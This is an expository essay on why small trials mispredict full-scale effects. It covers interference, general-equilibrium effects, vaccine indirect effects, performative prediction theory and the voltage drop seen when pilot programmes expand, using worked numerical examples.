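# Effects that appear only at full deployment scale and escape small trials

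## What a small trial measures and what changes when everyone is treated

Some effects of a medicine, a policy or a piece of software appear only once most of a population uses it. A trial on a few hundred people can correctly measure the treatment's effect on them and still badly mispredict its effect on everyone. Occasionally the prediction is wrong by a factor of ten or has the wrong sign. Epidemiologists have seen this with vaccines, economists with subsidies and training schemes, and technology companies with changes to their own marketplaces.

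A pilot, or small trial, tests a treatment on a small part of the population or system that would eventually use it. The treatment is whatever is being tested, such as a drug, a tuition grant or a new website layout. The experimenter usually assigns people at random to a treatment group, which gets the treatment, or a control group, which does not, and then compares the two groups' average outcomes. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ on average only in the treatment. Technology firms call this an A/B test. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2019) describes how a company shows different designs to a small sample of users and then gives the best one to everybody.

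That last step, from the sample to everybody, also assumes that one person's treatment does not affect other people's outcomes. This is a safe assumption for a blood-pressure drug, because one patient's pill does nothing to another patient's arteries. When one person's outcome does depend on whether others receive the treatment, statisticians call it interference. Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017), in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, trace the no-interference assumption to the statistician David Cox in 1958 and its now standard wording to Donald Rubin in 1980. They also remark that researchers are so used to the assumption that they often do not mention making it.

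### The trial effect and the full-scale effect

A little notation makes the problem exact. Let Y(z, s) stand for the average outcome of people with treatment z when a share s of the population receives the treatment. Here z is 1 for treated people and 0 for untreated people, and s (economists also call it saturation) runs from near 0 in a pilot to 1 at full deployment. Then:

- trial effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)
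- full-scale effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

Y(1, 0) is the outcome of treated people when they are so few that their treatment does not noticeably affect the rest of the population. The 0 stands for a treated share near zero, since at exactly zero there would be no treated people.

Subtracting one line from the other leaves Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0), which is how much a treated person's outcome changes when everybody else gets the treatment too. A pilot gives no observation of Y(1, 1), because s stays near 0. Without interference, this difference is zero, so the trial effect equals the full-scale effect. *Regression adjustments for estimating the global treatment effect in experiments with interference* (2018) calls the full-scale effect the global average treatment effect, which reduces to the ordinary average treatment effect when there is no interference.

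The notation simplifies in two ways. It represents other people's treatment only by the share treated, though who is treated may also matter a good deal. Vaccinating ten nurses, for example, affects others differently from vaccinating ten people who live in isolation. It also represents the treatment as the same at every share, which expanded programmes often fail to achieve.

### Coaching for 200 jobs

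Suppose a town has 1,000 applicants for 200 jobs, so each applicant has a 20% chance of getting one. A charity coaches 10 randomly chosen applicants in writing applications and interviewing, which raises their chance to 40%. On average, four of them find work instead of two. The other 990 now compete for 196 jobs, two fewer than they would otherwise have had, and their chance falls from 20% to 19.8%. The charity's evaluators correctly report a benefit of about 20 percentage points.

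Encouraged, the charity coaches all 1,000. There are still 200 jobs. The average chance is 20%, exactly what it was before anyone had heard of coaching, and the full-scale effect on employment is zero. (Employers may gain if the coaching also makes people better at the work, but that is a different outcome from the one in the trial.)

The coaching may still be working. If employers are always twice as likely to pick a given coached applicant as a given uncoached one, no matter how many people the charity has coached, the chances are as follows.

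| Share coached | Chance if coached | Chance if uncoached | Difference | Average over all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 20% |
| 10% | 36.4% | 18.2% | 18.2 points | 20% |
| 50% | 26.7% | 13.3% | 13.3 points | 20% |
| 90% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 10.5 points | 20% |

Coached applicants do better than uncoached ones at every share, so every applicant has a good reason to sign up, and a trial at any of these shares would find a benefit. The last column is the same at every share. The only uncoached applicant in town would have a 10% chance, half of what it was at the start, so by then people need coaching just to keep the chance they started with.

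A second town has the same 1,000 applicants, but its employers will hire anyone who passes a skills test. Coaching raises the pass rate from 20% to 40%. The charity coaches 10 people and finds a benefit of 20 percentage points, as in the town with fixed jobs. When it coaches all 1,000, employers hire 400, so the full-scale effect is also 20 points. In principle, the evaluators could have told the towns apart by examining the control group closely, since the 990 uncoached applicants get 196 jobs in the town with fixed jobs and 198 on average in the town where hiring can expand. But where hiring can expand, that count varies by chance by a dozen or so in either direction from year to year, so a difference of two jobs is too small to detect.

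Real labour markets fall somewhere between these towns, though a few may fall outside that range. Mushfiq Mobarak, a Yale economist interviewed in *Scaling up good ideas is really, really hard* (Piper, 2018), gives the example of a charity that trains workers and a government that responds by bringing in a factory to employ them. The benefit at scale could then exceed anything the training would achieve for a handful of people.

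More data of the same kind would not show which town one is in. The charity could repeat its pilot in 100 towns with fixed jobs, coach 1,000 people in all and estimate the 20 points quite precisely, but the share treated would still be 1% in each town. Sävje and colleagues define an effect that can still be estimated under interference. It is the effect of changing one person's treatment while holding everyone else's fixed, averaged over all the people in the experiment and all the assignments that the design could have produced. When interference is limited, the ordinary comparison of treated and control groups converges to this quantity as the sample grows. Many published trials that ignored interference may therefore have produced a meaningful number, but that number describes the experiment as it was run. The contrast between treating everyone and treating no one is a separate quantity.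 Sävje and colleagues cite a proof by Basse and Airoldi that under similar conditions no estimator converges to it, however large the sample, even when the researcher knows who interferes with whom.

### Prices, wages and infections

Economists describe the same gap as the difference between partial and general equilibrium. In a partial-equilibrium analysis, they examine what a treatment does if prices, wages and other people's behaviour stay the same, while in a general-equilibrium analysis they allow these to change. A general-equilibrium effect is a change in prices, wages or other people's behaviour that follows once many people receive the treatment.

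College subsidies are the textbook case, and Wager and Xu set out the algebra. Let V(a, c) be the average net value of enrolling in college, where a is the wage premium that a degree brings and c is the cost of attending. A subsidy p lowers the cost to c − p. In a small trial the premium stays at its old level, a(0), so the trial measures

V(a(0), c − p) − V(a(0), c).

If every school-leaver gets the subsidy, more of them enrol, graduates become less scarce, and the premium falls to some lower value a(p). The effect of the policy is therefore

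V(a(p), c − p) − V(a(0), c).

The two expressions differ only in the premium, which is a(0) in one and a(p) in the other. A smaller premium makes college less attractive, so the trial overstates the effect. In *General Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, Heckman, Lochner and Taber estimated the size of this overstatement using a model economy in which successive generations choose how much schooling to get and wages respond to those choices. They found that tuition policy changed enrolment by about a tenth as much as the standard studies of individual students implied. This result comes from a simulation, and the factor of ten depends on how the model represents the labour market, but it does show that the gap can be very large even when the small studies are done well.

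Information can lose its value in the same way. 3ie, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, describes a pilot that sent market prices by mobile phone to one group of farmers and kept them from a control group. The farmers who received the prices profited from knowing something their competitors did not. 3ie argues that they should not be expected to make the same profits once every farmer in the market gets the same message. Mobarak gives a similar example about livestock in Piper's article. One family with a free goat can sell the milk, but if every family has a goat, the prices of milk and goats fall.

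The full-scale effect can have the opposite sign to the trial effect. For example, a trial might measure how a fertiliser that raises yields by 20% affects farmers' incomes. The few farmers in the trial sell 20% more at the going price, so they earn 20% more. If all farmers use the fertiliser and the price has to drop by 30% before buyers will take the extra crop, each farmer earns 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 of their old income, a loss of 16%, while consumers benefit from the lower price.

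For infectious diseases, small trials usually understate a treatment's benefit rather than overstate it. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* (Halloran, 2024) draws on Ronald Ross's 1916 distinction between events whose frequency depends on how many people they have already affected and events whose frequency does not. Halloran writes the rate at which a susceptible person catches an infection as the product of the person's number of contacts per unit of time, the probability of transmission at each contact, and the proportion of people who are currently infectious. A vaccine lowers the transmission probability for whoever receives it. Mass vaccination can also lower the proportion of people who are infectious, which protects everyone, vaccinated or not.

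The main trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine found 8 cases in about 2,214 person-years among the vaccinated and 162 in about 2,222 among those on placebo, an efficacy of 95%. The trial had far too few participants to change how much virus was circulating, so the 95% compares Y(1, 0) with Y(0, 0) as a ratio. To measure the other effects, Halloran compares a population where some people are vaccinated with another where none are. The indirect effect is the difference between unvaccinated people in the two populations, Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0). The total effect, Y(1, s) − Y(0, 0), is the difference between vaccinated people in the partly vaccinated population and people in the unvaccinated one. The overall effect is the difference between the two population averages. At s = 1, the total and overall effects both equal the full-scale effect.

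Even a mediocre vaccine can have a much larger effect when everyone receives it than its trial efficacy suggests. A vaccine that halves the chance of catching a disease at each contact would have an efficacy of roughly 50% in a trial. If each case infects 1.8 others on average without the vaccine, vaccinating everyone lowers that number to 0.9, so outbreaks shrink and die out.

Theory sometimes does not settle whether an effect will be weaker or stronger when everyone is treated than in a small trial. Wager and Xu consider subsidies for renewable electricity. Subsidised producers take demand from one another, which weakens the effect on renewable output, but the subsidies may also drive out fossil-fuel plants and make room for new renewable ones, which strengthens it.

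### Five reasons why results change with scale

Interference is the reason with the most developed mathematics. It is one of five.

- A pilot usually has carefully chosen staff, close supervision and willing participants, while the expanded programme has to make do with whoever is available and whoever turns up. The resulting fall in measured benefit between the pilot and the expanded version is the voltage drop.
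- Rare events need many exposures before anybody sees one. A harm that strikes one user in 10,000 will probably not occur at all in a trial of 1,000 people, but will strike about 100 of the first million users.
- Treated people affect one another, and the untreated as well, by competing for the same jobs, moving prices or passing on infections. This is interference, and it can make the full-scale effect larger or smaller than the trial effect.
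- The environment adapts, as when a government cuts its own food aid because a charity has opened hundreds of food banks. Attackers adapt too, because a larger installed base (the number of people or machines that use a system) means more victims for the same work.
- Small effects accumulate over time. A skill that fades by 0.1% a month is down 0.3% at the end of a three-month trial and about 11% after ten years.

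Adding people to a trial reliably fixes only the problem of rare events if the design, staff and duration stay the same and the trial still covers a small share of the population. A trial of 30,000 people has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a harm that affects one user in 10,000, against about 10% for a trial of 1,000, though investigators may not connect a single case with the treatment. A larger sample helps somewhat with effects that accumulate, because it can detect a smaller monthly change, but only a longer trial can show whether the change continues, levels off or reverses. Changes in delivery stay hidden as long as the original team runs everything, and appear only if the trial grows so large that the team has to recruit and delegate as the final programme would.

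With interference, enlarging the trial can add a new error. Wager and Xu give the example of a road toll. If the authorities raise it for only some drivers, those drivers stay at home, the roads clear, and drivers who pay the old toll go out more. The control group now drives more than it would without the experiment, so the comparison exaggerates the toll's effect, and a larger treatment group makes the exaggeration worse. It would help to vary the share treated across separate communities, as some experiments do.

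Adaptation is hard to study in a trial because people adapt only if the trial is large enough to matter to them. *From Proof of Concept to Scalable Policies* (Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues, 2016) describes an anti-corruption reform of a workfare scheme in the Indian state of Bihar, nominally a pilot, that covered almost 3,000 village councils and 33 million people. The experiment found a significant fall in corruption, but local officials, who stood to lose illicit income, lobbied the state government until it cancelled the reform. Banerjee and colleagues point out that a smaller pilot would have had fewer and weaker enemies and might have run more smoothly, but would have missed the political reaction. In this case, making the pilot large enough to reveal the opposition also exposed it to opposition strong enough to end it. Attackers can avoid revealing themselves during a trial by waiting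 until full deployment.

Small trials are still worth running. In the coaching example, the evaluators could have predicted the outcome in either town if they had also known whether employers would create jobs for better applicants. Wager and Xu make the general point that if people affect one another only through a few aggregate quantities, such as the total supply in a marketplace, then small individual experiments plus a model of how those quantities respond can predict the effect of a small change for everybody. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) uses a similar method with prices, assuming that each person's outcome depends only on their own treatment and on market prices. These methods require someone to know, or guess correctly, how people affect one another, and a pilot that treats a tiny share of people cannot supply that knowledge, however much data it collects.

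Scale matters particularly for artificial intelligence because the reasoning behind a system's output can be too long, too technical or too well hidden inside the model for anyone to check. A client who could follow an adviser's reasoning for the coaching scheme would probably ask how many jobs there were. When people can't check the reasoning, they judge the advice by whether it worked, which is a limited test. The first results come from small trials and early adopters, when few competitors have the same tool and few attackers have taken an interest in it. An AI system that writes job applications could earn an excellent and accurate record in those months, both in the town with 200 jobs and in the town where hiring can expand.

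## The theory of predictions that change what they predict

A navigation app may correctly tell 10 drivers that a back road is quick. If it tells 1,000 drivers, they fill the road and the forecast turns out wrong. Researchers call a prediction performative when its use changes the outcome or the data that it predicts. The app's forecast is self-defeating because people's reactions to it make the predicted outcome less likely. Other forecasts are self-fulfilling. Depositors who expect a bank to fail may withdraw their money and cause the failure they expected.

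### Public forecasts that still come true

The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948, but economists had started arguing about the problem earlier. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), describes a 1928 thesis by Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory. Morgenstern thought nobody could forecast the economy with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did and so invalidate itself.

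Two papers from 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and one by Herbert Simon on election forecasts, argued that a prediction can come true even if publishing it affects the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't influence events, from public ones, which can, and asked when a public prediction could still be correct.

Suppose 1,000 drivers are leaving a concert. The back road takes 15 minutes when it is empty, plus one minute for every 40 cars. A share s of the drivers use an app that forecasts the back road's travel time, and the rest stay on the main road. If the forecast is 15 minutes, all the app's users take the back road. If it is 40 minutes, none of them do, and in between their number falls steadily as the forecast rises. With ŷ for the forecast, the actual time in minutes is

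R(ŷ) = 15 + s(40 − ŷ).

When 1% of drivers use the app, a forecast of 15 minutes for the back road leads 10 drivers to take it, and the trip takes 15.25 minutes. When everyone uses the app, the same forecast leads 1,000 drivers to take the back road, and the trip takes 40 minutes.

A correct public forecast exists for the second case. If the app publishes 27.5 minutes, 500 drivers take the back road, and it takes them 27.5 minutes. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that at least one such forecast always exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and varies continuously with the forecast. The outcome cannot fall below the lowest possible forecast or rise above the highest, so the forecast and the outcome must be equal at some point in that range.

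Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that the proof gives no method for finding that forecast. To find it, the app's developers would need to know how drivers react when everyone sees the forecast. In a pilot, few drivers see the forecasts, so the developers would find them very accurate but learn very little about R at s = 1.

In 1976, Robert Lucas raised a closely related problem for economic policy, now known as the Lucas critique. A relationship estimated from past data, such as the one between inflation and unemployment, reflects how people behaved under the policies of the time. If a government uses that relationship to choose a new policy, people may revise their expectations, and the relationship may no longer hold.

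### When retraining settles down

Machine learning mostly developed without these ideas. Its standard theory assumes that data come from a fixed source that the model does not affect. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) replaced that assumption with a framework that uses four symbols.

- θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions.
- z = (x, y) is one data point, made up of a person's features x and outcome y.
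- ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, a measure of the model's error on that data point.
- D(θ) is the distribution of data points that results when someone deploys the model θ. The rule that assigns a distribution to each model is the distribution map.

A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ appears twice because changing the model changes both the predictions and the data. In ordinary machine learning, D would be the same for every θ.

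Developers who notice that their data have shifted usually retrain. They deploy a model θₜ, collect data from D(θₜ), and choose the model with the lowest average loss on those data as θₜ₊₁. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. They call it performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which retraining converges to a single stable model. It uses three more numbers.

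- ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. If two models' parameters differ by a distance d, the distributions they produce differ by at most εd. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, counting work as probability moved times distance.
- β limits how strongly the loss responds to data. If a data point moves by some distance, the slope of the loss with respect to θ changes by at most β times that distance. The theorem puts the same limit on changes in θ.
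- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. A large γ means that the best model for a given dataset stays almost where it is when the data change a little.

Retraining converges if ε < γ/β. Suppose the developers change the deployed model by a distance d. The data then shift by at most εd, and the slope of the average loss changes by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upwards by at least γ, the best model moves by at most βεd/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two candidate models by εβ/γ or less. If this factor is below 1, the successive models converge to one point. If it is 1 or more, the population's reaction to each correction can be as large as the correction, and convergence is not guaranteed.

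The concert traffic example shows both cases. With squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 2, and ε is s, the share of drivers who use the app. If the developers always publish the last observed time, their forecasts in the pilot, where s = 0.01, would settle almost at once. If half of drivers use the app, the forecasts go from 15 to 27.5, 21.25 and 24.4 minutes, and eventually settle near 23.3. If everyone uses it, the forecasts alternate between 15 and 40 minutes indefinitely, because publishing either time leads to the other.

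Perdomo and colleagues also give an example with no stable model. The outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least 1/2, and 1 whenever it is lower, so every retrained prediction becomes wrong once it is deployed. They show that retraining can fail if any one of the theorem's assumptions does not hold. With a linear loss, for example, retraining can alternate between two extremes forever, even if the population is only very slightly sensitive to the model.

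Convergence may also be too slow to help. If each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by 0.9, developers need 22 rounds to cut that distance to a tenth, and they have to wait for people to finish reacting to one round before starting the next.

### A stable model can be worse than an unstable one

In the concert example a perfect forecast is possible, so the stable forecast is also optimal. Usually some uncertainty remains, and then the two can differ. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, which can stand for an exam. Let x be 1 for students who took a preparatory course and −1 for those who did not, and let y be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The model forecasts a pass probability of 1/2 + θx. The true probability is

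1/2 + μx + εθx,

where μ is the difference associated with the course and ε is the strength of the forecast's own influence. Teachers might, for instance, give more attention to students whom they expect to pass. The loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome.

On data from a deployed model θₜ, the best forecast is the pass rate that the model has brought about, so retraining gives θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ. The stable model is the one for which both sides are equal, θ = μ/(1 − ε). To find the optimal model, one averages the squared error over passes and fails, which gives

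PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

This is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the models compare as follows for students who took the course.

| Model | θ | Forecast | Actual pass rate | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before any deployment | 0.100 | 60% | 62.5% | 0.235 |
| Stable | 0.133 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.232 |
| Optimal | 0.200 | 70% | 65% | 0.230 |

The stable model's forecasts match the pass rates exactly. The optimal model exaggerates by 5 percentage points but still has the lower average error, because its exaggeration pushes pass rates away from 50% in both directions and makes results easier to predict. Students who skipped the course pass 35% of the time under the optimal model and 36.7% under the stable one. "Optimal" refers only to the loss that the developers chose, not to what is best for these students.

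Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to reduce performative risk. Learning fits the model to the current data, and steering moves the data to where prediction is easier. The optimal model's gain comes entirely from steering. Its average loss on data collected under the stable model would be 0.237, so anyone evaluating it on existing records would reject it.

The two models differ little here, as Perdomo and colleagues prove they must when sensitivity is low. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. At high sensitivity the stable model can be very poor. In the extreme case an outcome follows its forecast, so that a forecast of 30% produces a 30% chance and a forecast of 100% produces certainty. Every forecast is then correct on average. A forecaster who announces 50% for everybody is perfectly calibrated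 but explains none of the variation in outcomes, while one who announces 100% never makes an error.

Perdomo shows that this problem is quite general. When predictions influence outcomes but don't change people's features, an efficient procedure can always find predictions that match the outcomes they produce. This holds without any limit on ε, even if people's reactions change abruptly. But such predictions can also have the highest performative risk of any in the class under comparison, and someone who checked only whether forecasts matched results would miss this.

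A prediction can do harm when it comes true because people acted on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes a hospital model that predicts a patient will probably die. Doctors may then withdraw life-saving treatment, and the death is recorded as a correct prediction. Retraining on those records makes the model overestimate the risk for similar patients. A model that predicts hospital readmission can instead come to underestimate risk. If staff follow up with high-risk patients and keep them out of hospital, the retrained model rates similar patients as safe, and they may not get the follow-up.

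### Reacting to one's own score or to everyone's

Whether a small trial can reveal a performative effect depends on what people react to. Suppose every student currently gets a forecast from the stable model, and the developers try the optimal model on a random 1% of them.

If teachers react to each student's own forecast, course-takers in the trial group pass 65% of the time, and the developers measure an average loss of 0.230, the same loss they would measure at full deployment.

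Now suppose teachers form a single expectation of all students from the average forecast they have seen. New forecasts for 1% of students barely move that average, so the pass rate stays at about 63.3% in the trial group and outside it. The developers measure a loss of about 0.237 for the new model and 0.232 for the old one. They reject the new model, although its loss would have been 0.230 if every student had received its forecasts.

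Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, express the difference in the notation of causal inference, where "do" means that someone sets a quantity deliberately. When people affect one another,

E[Yᵢ | Xᵢ = x, do(f = f_new)] ≠ E[Yᵢ | Xᵢ = x, do(Ŷᵢ = f_new(x))].

The left-hand side is the expected outcome of person i when the whole population gets the new model f_new. The right-hand side is the same person's expected outcome when only their own prediction, Ŷᵢ, changes to what the new model would give them. A small trial estimates the right-hand side. This is another case of interference, with a prediction as the treatment.

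Many real systems provoke both kinds of reaction. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, contrast navigation apps with school systems that predict which students may fail to graduate. A driver's travel time depends heavily on what the app tells other drivers. A student's chance of graduating depends mainly on whether they get extra help because of their own risk score, so a trial on some students could be informative. This holds only while the school can help every flagged student. If the number of tutors is fixed, tutoring one student because of a high score leaves less help for others, much as coached applicants took jobs from uncoached ones.

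### Performative power

Morgenstern had already noticed that a single dominant forecast has more influence than several competing ones. Moritz Hardt and colleagues turned this into a measure, performative power, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain in their survey. It is the largest average change that a firm could cause among its participants:

P = max over f in F of the average over u in U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

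U is the set of participants and F is the set of actions open to the firm, such as changes to its algorithm. For a participant u, z(u) is their data under current conditions and z_f(u) is what their data would be if the firm took action f. The function dist measures how far apart the two are. (Strictly, the definition uses a supremum, which covers cases where the firm can approach a largest value without reaching it.)

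In the concert example, the participants are all 1,000 concert-goers, and the distance is 1 for a driver who changes road and 0 for one who does not. If the app currently publishes 27.5 minutes, half its users take the back road. Publishing 15 minutes instead could move the other half onto that road, and publishing 40 could move the first half off it. The app's performative power is therefore s/2, where s is the share of drivers who use it. That is 0.5 if everyone uses the app and 0.005 in a pilot with 1% of drivers.

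Performative power, P, bounds how much a firm can gain from steering. Under suitable conditions, the performative risk of a model trained on current data exceeds that of the optimal model by at most a constant times P. A firm with no performative power can only fit its model to the world as it is. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a firm to a seller too small to influence the market price.

They also report results from a simple economic model in which users incur costs to get better predictions. Power is greatest for a monopoly, rises when the firm can personalise its predictions, and falls when users have alternatives. If two platforms offer perfect substitutes, neither has any power. That last result requires users to see no difference between the services and to switch freely, and few real services are so interchangeable.

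### Learning people's reactions from past predictions

Developers would like to predict these effects from data they already hold. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues studied when that is possible, assuming that predictions affect only outcomes and that each person reacts to their own prediction. This is difficult because most models are deterministic, so they always make the same prediction for people with the same features. If outcomes differ between two groups, the difference may come from the features, the predictions, or both.

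In the exam example, the developers deploy θ = 0.1 and see that 62.5% of course-takers pass, so μ + 0.1ε = 0.125. This is consistent with μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, and also with μ = 0.125 and ε = 0, in which case forecasts have no influence. Data from more students would not distinguish these two cases. But if the developers randomly give half the students forecasts from a model with θ = 0.2, and 65% of the course-takers in that half pass, they can subtract one equation from the other and find ε = 0.25.

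Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three solutions, of which the most direct is to randomise the predictions. The second works when the model's predictions vary with the features in a more complicated way than outcomes would on their own, so that the extra complexity in the outcomes must come from the predictions. The third works when the model sorts people into classes, because people just above and just below a threshold are nearly identical but get different predictions. The last two require further assumptions, chiefly that the effects of features and predictions add together. All three require recorded predictions, which few public datasets include.

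Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the approach on US census data with simulated reactions added. When predictions were deterministic and as simple as the underlying relationship, including them as an input worsened forecasts for a newly deployed model. Under each of the three favourable conditions, including them made the forecasts about as accurate as those of a model trained on data from the new deployment. Because the researchers wrote the reactions themselves, the experiment confirms the mathematics but does not show how often real systems meet the conditions.

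The same approach can test a system already in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention an evaluation of a dropout warning system used across Wisconsin's high schools. If the warnings lead to effective help, a high risk score should itself make a student less likely to drop out, once the analysis accounts for the student's features.

To learn through randomisation how interest rates affect repayment, a bank would have to assign the rates at random, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that lending rules are an obstacle. Randomised experiments also largely miss people's reactions to the scores that everyone receives. If the whole population saw the same mixture of forecasts, those reactions would affect both groups equally and disappear from the comparison. To measure them, developers would need data from populations in which different shares of people had received the predictions.

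### Can anyone check the sensitivity condition?

There is much less evidence than theory. Kehrenberg and colleagues found that only a small part of the literature reports real-world experiments, and they know of no study that has collected a distribution map by deploying a series of models and recording the data each one produced. Most researchers add simulated reactions to a real dataset. Perdomo and colleagues did this with credit records, simulating applicants who adjust their details to get a loan. Fybish and Susnjak cite medical research in which the expectations behind resuscitation decisions influenced whether patients survived. That research is evidence that predictions can fulfil themselves, but it does not measure ε for any deployed model.

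Measuring ε is hard because it is an upper limit over every pair of models that the developers might deploy. After deploying two models, they can divide the shift in the data by the difference in parameters, and ε must be at least as large as that ratio. They might find that the theorem's condition fails, but they can never confirm that it holds, because an untried pair of models could produce a larger ratio. This can happen when people ignore a score until it crosses a threshold.

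A pilot can also give a badly misleading estimate. With 1% of drivers using the app, its developers would measure a sensitivity of 0.01 and conclude that retraining would converge almost immediately. At full deployment, the sensitivity is 1 and retraining never converges. To correct the estimate by multiplying it by 100, they would already need to know that drivers react only through congestion.

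The basic framework assumes that a given model always produces the same data, and that people have finished reacting before anyone collects the data. But Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that traffic may adjust within hours while loan applicants may take years. They describe an extended framework in which only some people respond in each period. If 10% of those who have yet to adjust do so each month, a three-month trial will show about 27% of the eventual change.

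The other conditions also fit some modern systems poorly. The loss of a large neural network does not generally curve upwards in every direction of its parameters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report newer work that relaxes this requirement by measuring sensitivity to changes in predictions. This also seems a more natural choice, since people rarely know a model's parameters. Even then, the result can depend on who reacts. In one standard model of people who adapt their features to a classifier, a stable point exists if everybody adapts but can disappear if some people do nothing.

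Developers can still proceed carefully without knowing ε. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend changing a model in small steps and checking outcomes after each one, because predictions about a very different model depend more on untested assumptions. That advice suits a system that already serves most of a population. Moving from a pilot to full deployment is a large change even if the model's parameters stay the same, and ε does not measure this change because it compares different models at a fixed scale.

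## Comparisons of pilot programmes with their expanded versions

When researchers re-evaluate a programme after it has expanded, they often find a smaller benefit than in the pilot. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) cites examples from schools, public health, early childhood programmes and microfinance. The economist John List popularised the term "voltage drop" for this decline.

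A voltage drop can have several sources, which call for different remedies. The following sum separates them:

pilot estimate − full-scale effect = (pilot estimate − A) + (A − B) + (B − C)

- A is the true effect of the pilot as the researchers ran it.
- B is the true effect when the programme still treats only a few people, but they are the kind of people it will eventually serve, and the staff are the kind it will eventually employ.
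- C is the full-scale effect.

A and B cancel, so the sum always holds. Any difference between the pilot estimate and A is estimation error, which means the published number was wrong from the start. A − B is the delivery gap, the loss from giving a somewhat different programme to somewhat different people. B − C is the scale effect, caused by people, markets or institutions responding once many people are treated.

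### Five causes of voltage drop

*The Science of Using Science* (Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, 2019) presents a simple model of scaling with three elements: when evidence is strong enough to act on, the properties of the population, and the properties of the situation. *Advance the Science of Scaling*, a University of Chicago summary from the TMW Center, explains that the model follows a programme's net effect per person as the programme moves from a research setting to the whole population. List's book *The Voltage Effect* (2022) expands the three elements to five causes.

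- False positives: the programme never worked, and the pilot's good result was luck.
- Unrepresentative participants: the people in the pilot had more to gain than the people who came later.
- Unrepresentative settings: the pilot relied on conditions, such as an exceptional teacher, that the expanded programme can't reproduce.
- Spillovers: another name for interference.
- Rising costs of supply: the programme has to pay more for each additional worker or building, or accept worse ones.

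False positives are the easiest to quantify. Let π be the share of candidate programmes that really work, P the chance that a trial detects one that works (its statistical power), and α the chance that a useless programme passes the test anyway. The probability that a programme works, given one successful trial, is

πP / (πP + α(1 − π)).

If one candidate programme in ten works, power is 80% and α is 5%, a programme that succeeds in a pilot has a 64% probability of really working, so more than a third of successful pilots would be flukes. A second successful trial raises the probability to about 97%. With power of only 30%, the probability after one success is 40%. Repeating a small pilot is a good way to weed out false positives, but it does not address the other four causes if each repetition uses the same kind of people and staff.

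Even a very precise pilot can give misleading results if its participants are unrepresentative. Suppose a tutoring scheme raises test scores by 8 points for a quarter of children and has no effect on the rest. Parents are keener to enrol children who would benefit, so these children make up half of the pilot. The pilot correctly finds an average gain of 4 points among its participants, but the average gain across all children would be 2. Researchers also have reasons to recruit such families, because large effects are easier to detect and publish.

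If pilots regularly overstate benefits, it is puzzling that policymakers keep being disappointed. A government that knew the benefits were overstated by a factor of two would halve every estimate and get roughly what it expected. Al-Ubaydli and List, with Chien-Yu Lai, later built a model in which programmes can lose effectiveness when they expand even though everyone has rational expectations, meaning that nobody makes systematic mistakes given what they know. A key contributor is asymmetric information. For instance, a researcher may know that the pilot's site was unusually promising, while the official who reads the results can't tell that pilot from one at an ordinary site. The official can discount both results by an average amount, but will then expand some programmes that the researcher would have expected to do badly.

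### Government nudges and published nudges

A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a simpler letter or a reminder, that leaves people's options and financial incentives essentially unchanged. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the records of every trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for government agencies. After exclusions, they had 126 randomised trials of 243 nudges on more than 23 million people. They compared these with 26 trials from academic journals, which covered 74 nudges and about 505,000 people.

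The published nudges raised take-up of the desired behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points, from 26.0% in the control groups. The nudge units' trials raised it by an average of 1.4 points, from 17.2%. The units recorded all their trials whatever the outcome, so selective publication could not have affected their average.

Much of the gap seems to be estimation error. The median published nudge had 484 people in its treatment group, and DellaVigna and Linos calculate that such a trial could reliably detect an effect of 6.3 points or more. For the nudge units, the median treatment group was 10,006 people and the median detectable effect was 0.8 points. A trial that can reliably detect 6.3 points has a standard error of about 2.25 points, so an estimate has to exceed 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If a nudge really adds 1.4 points, about one such trial in eleven will find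 a significant increase, and the estimates from those trials will average 5.5 points. If journals favour significant results, those are the trials most likely to be published, and a reader who saw only them would think the nudge about four times as effective as it is, even if every researcher had analysed the data correctly.

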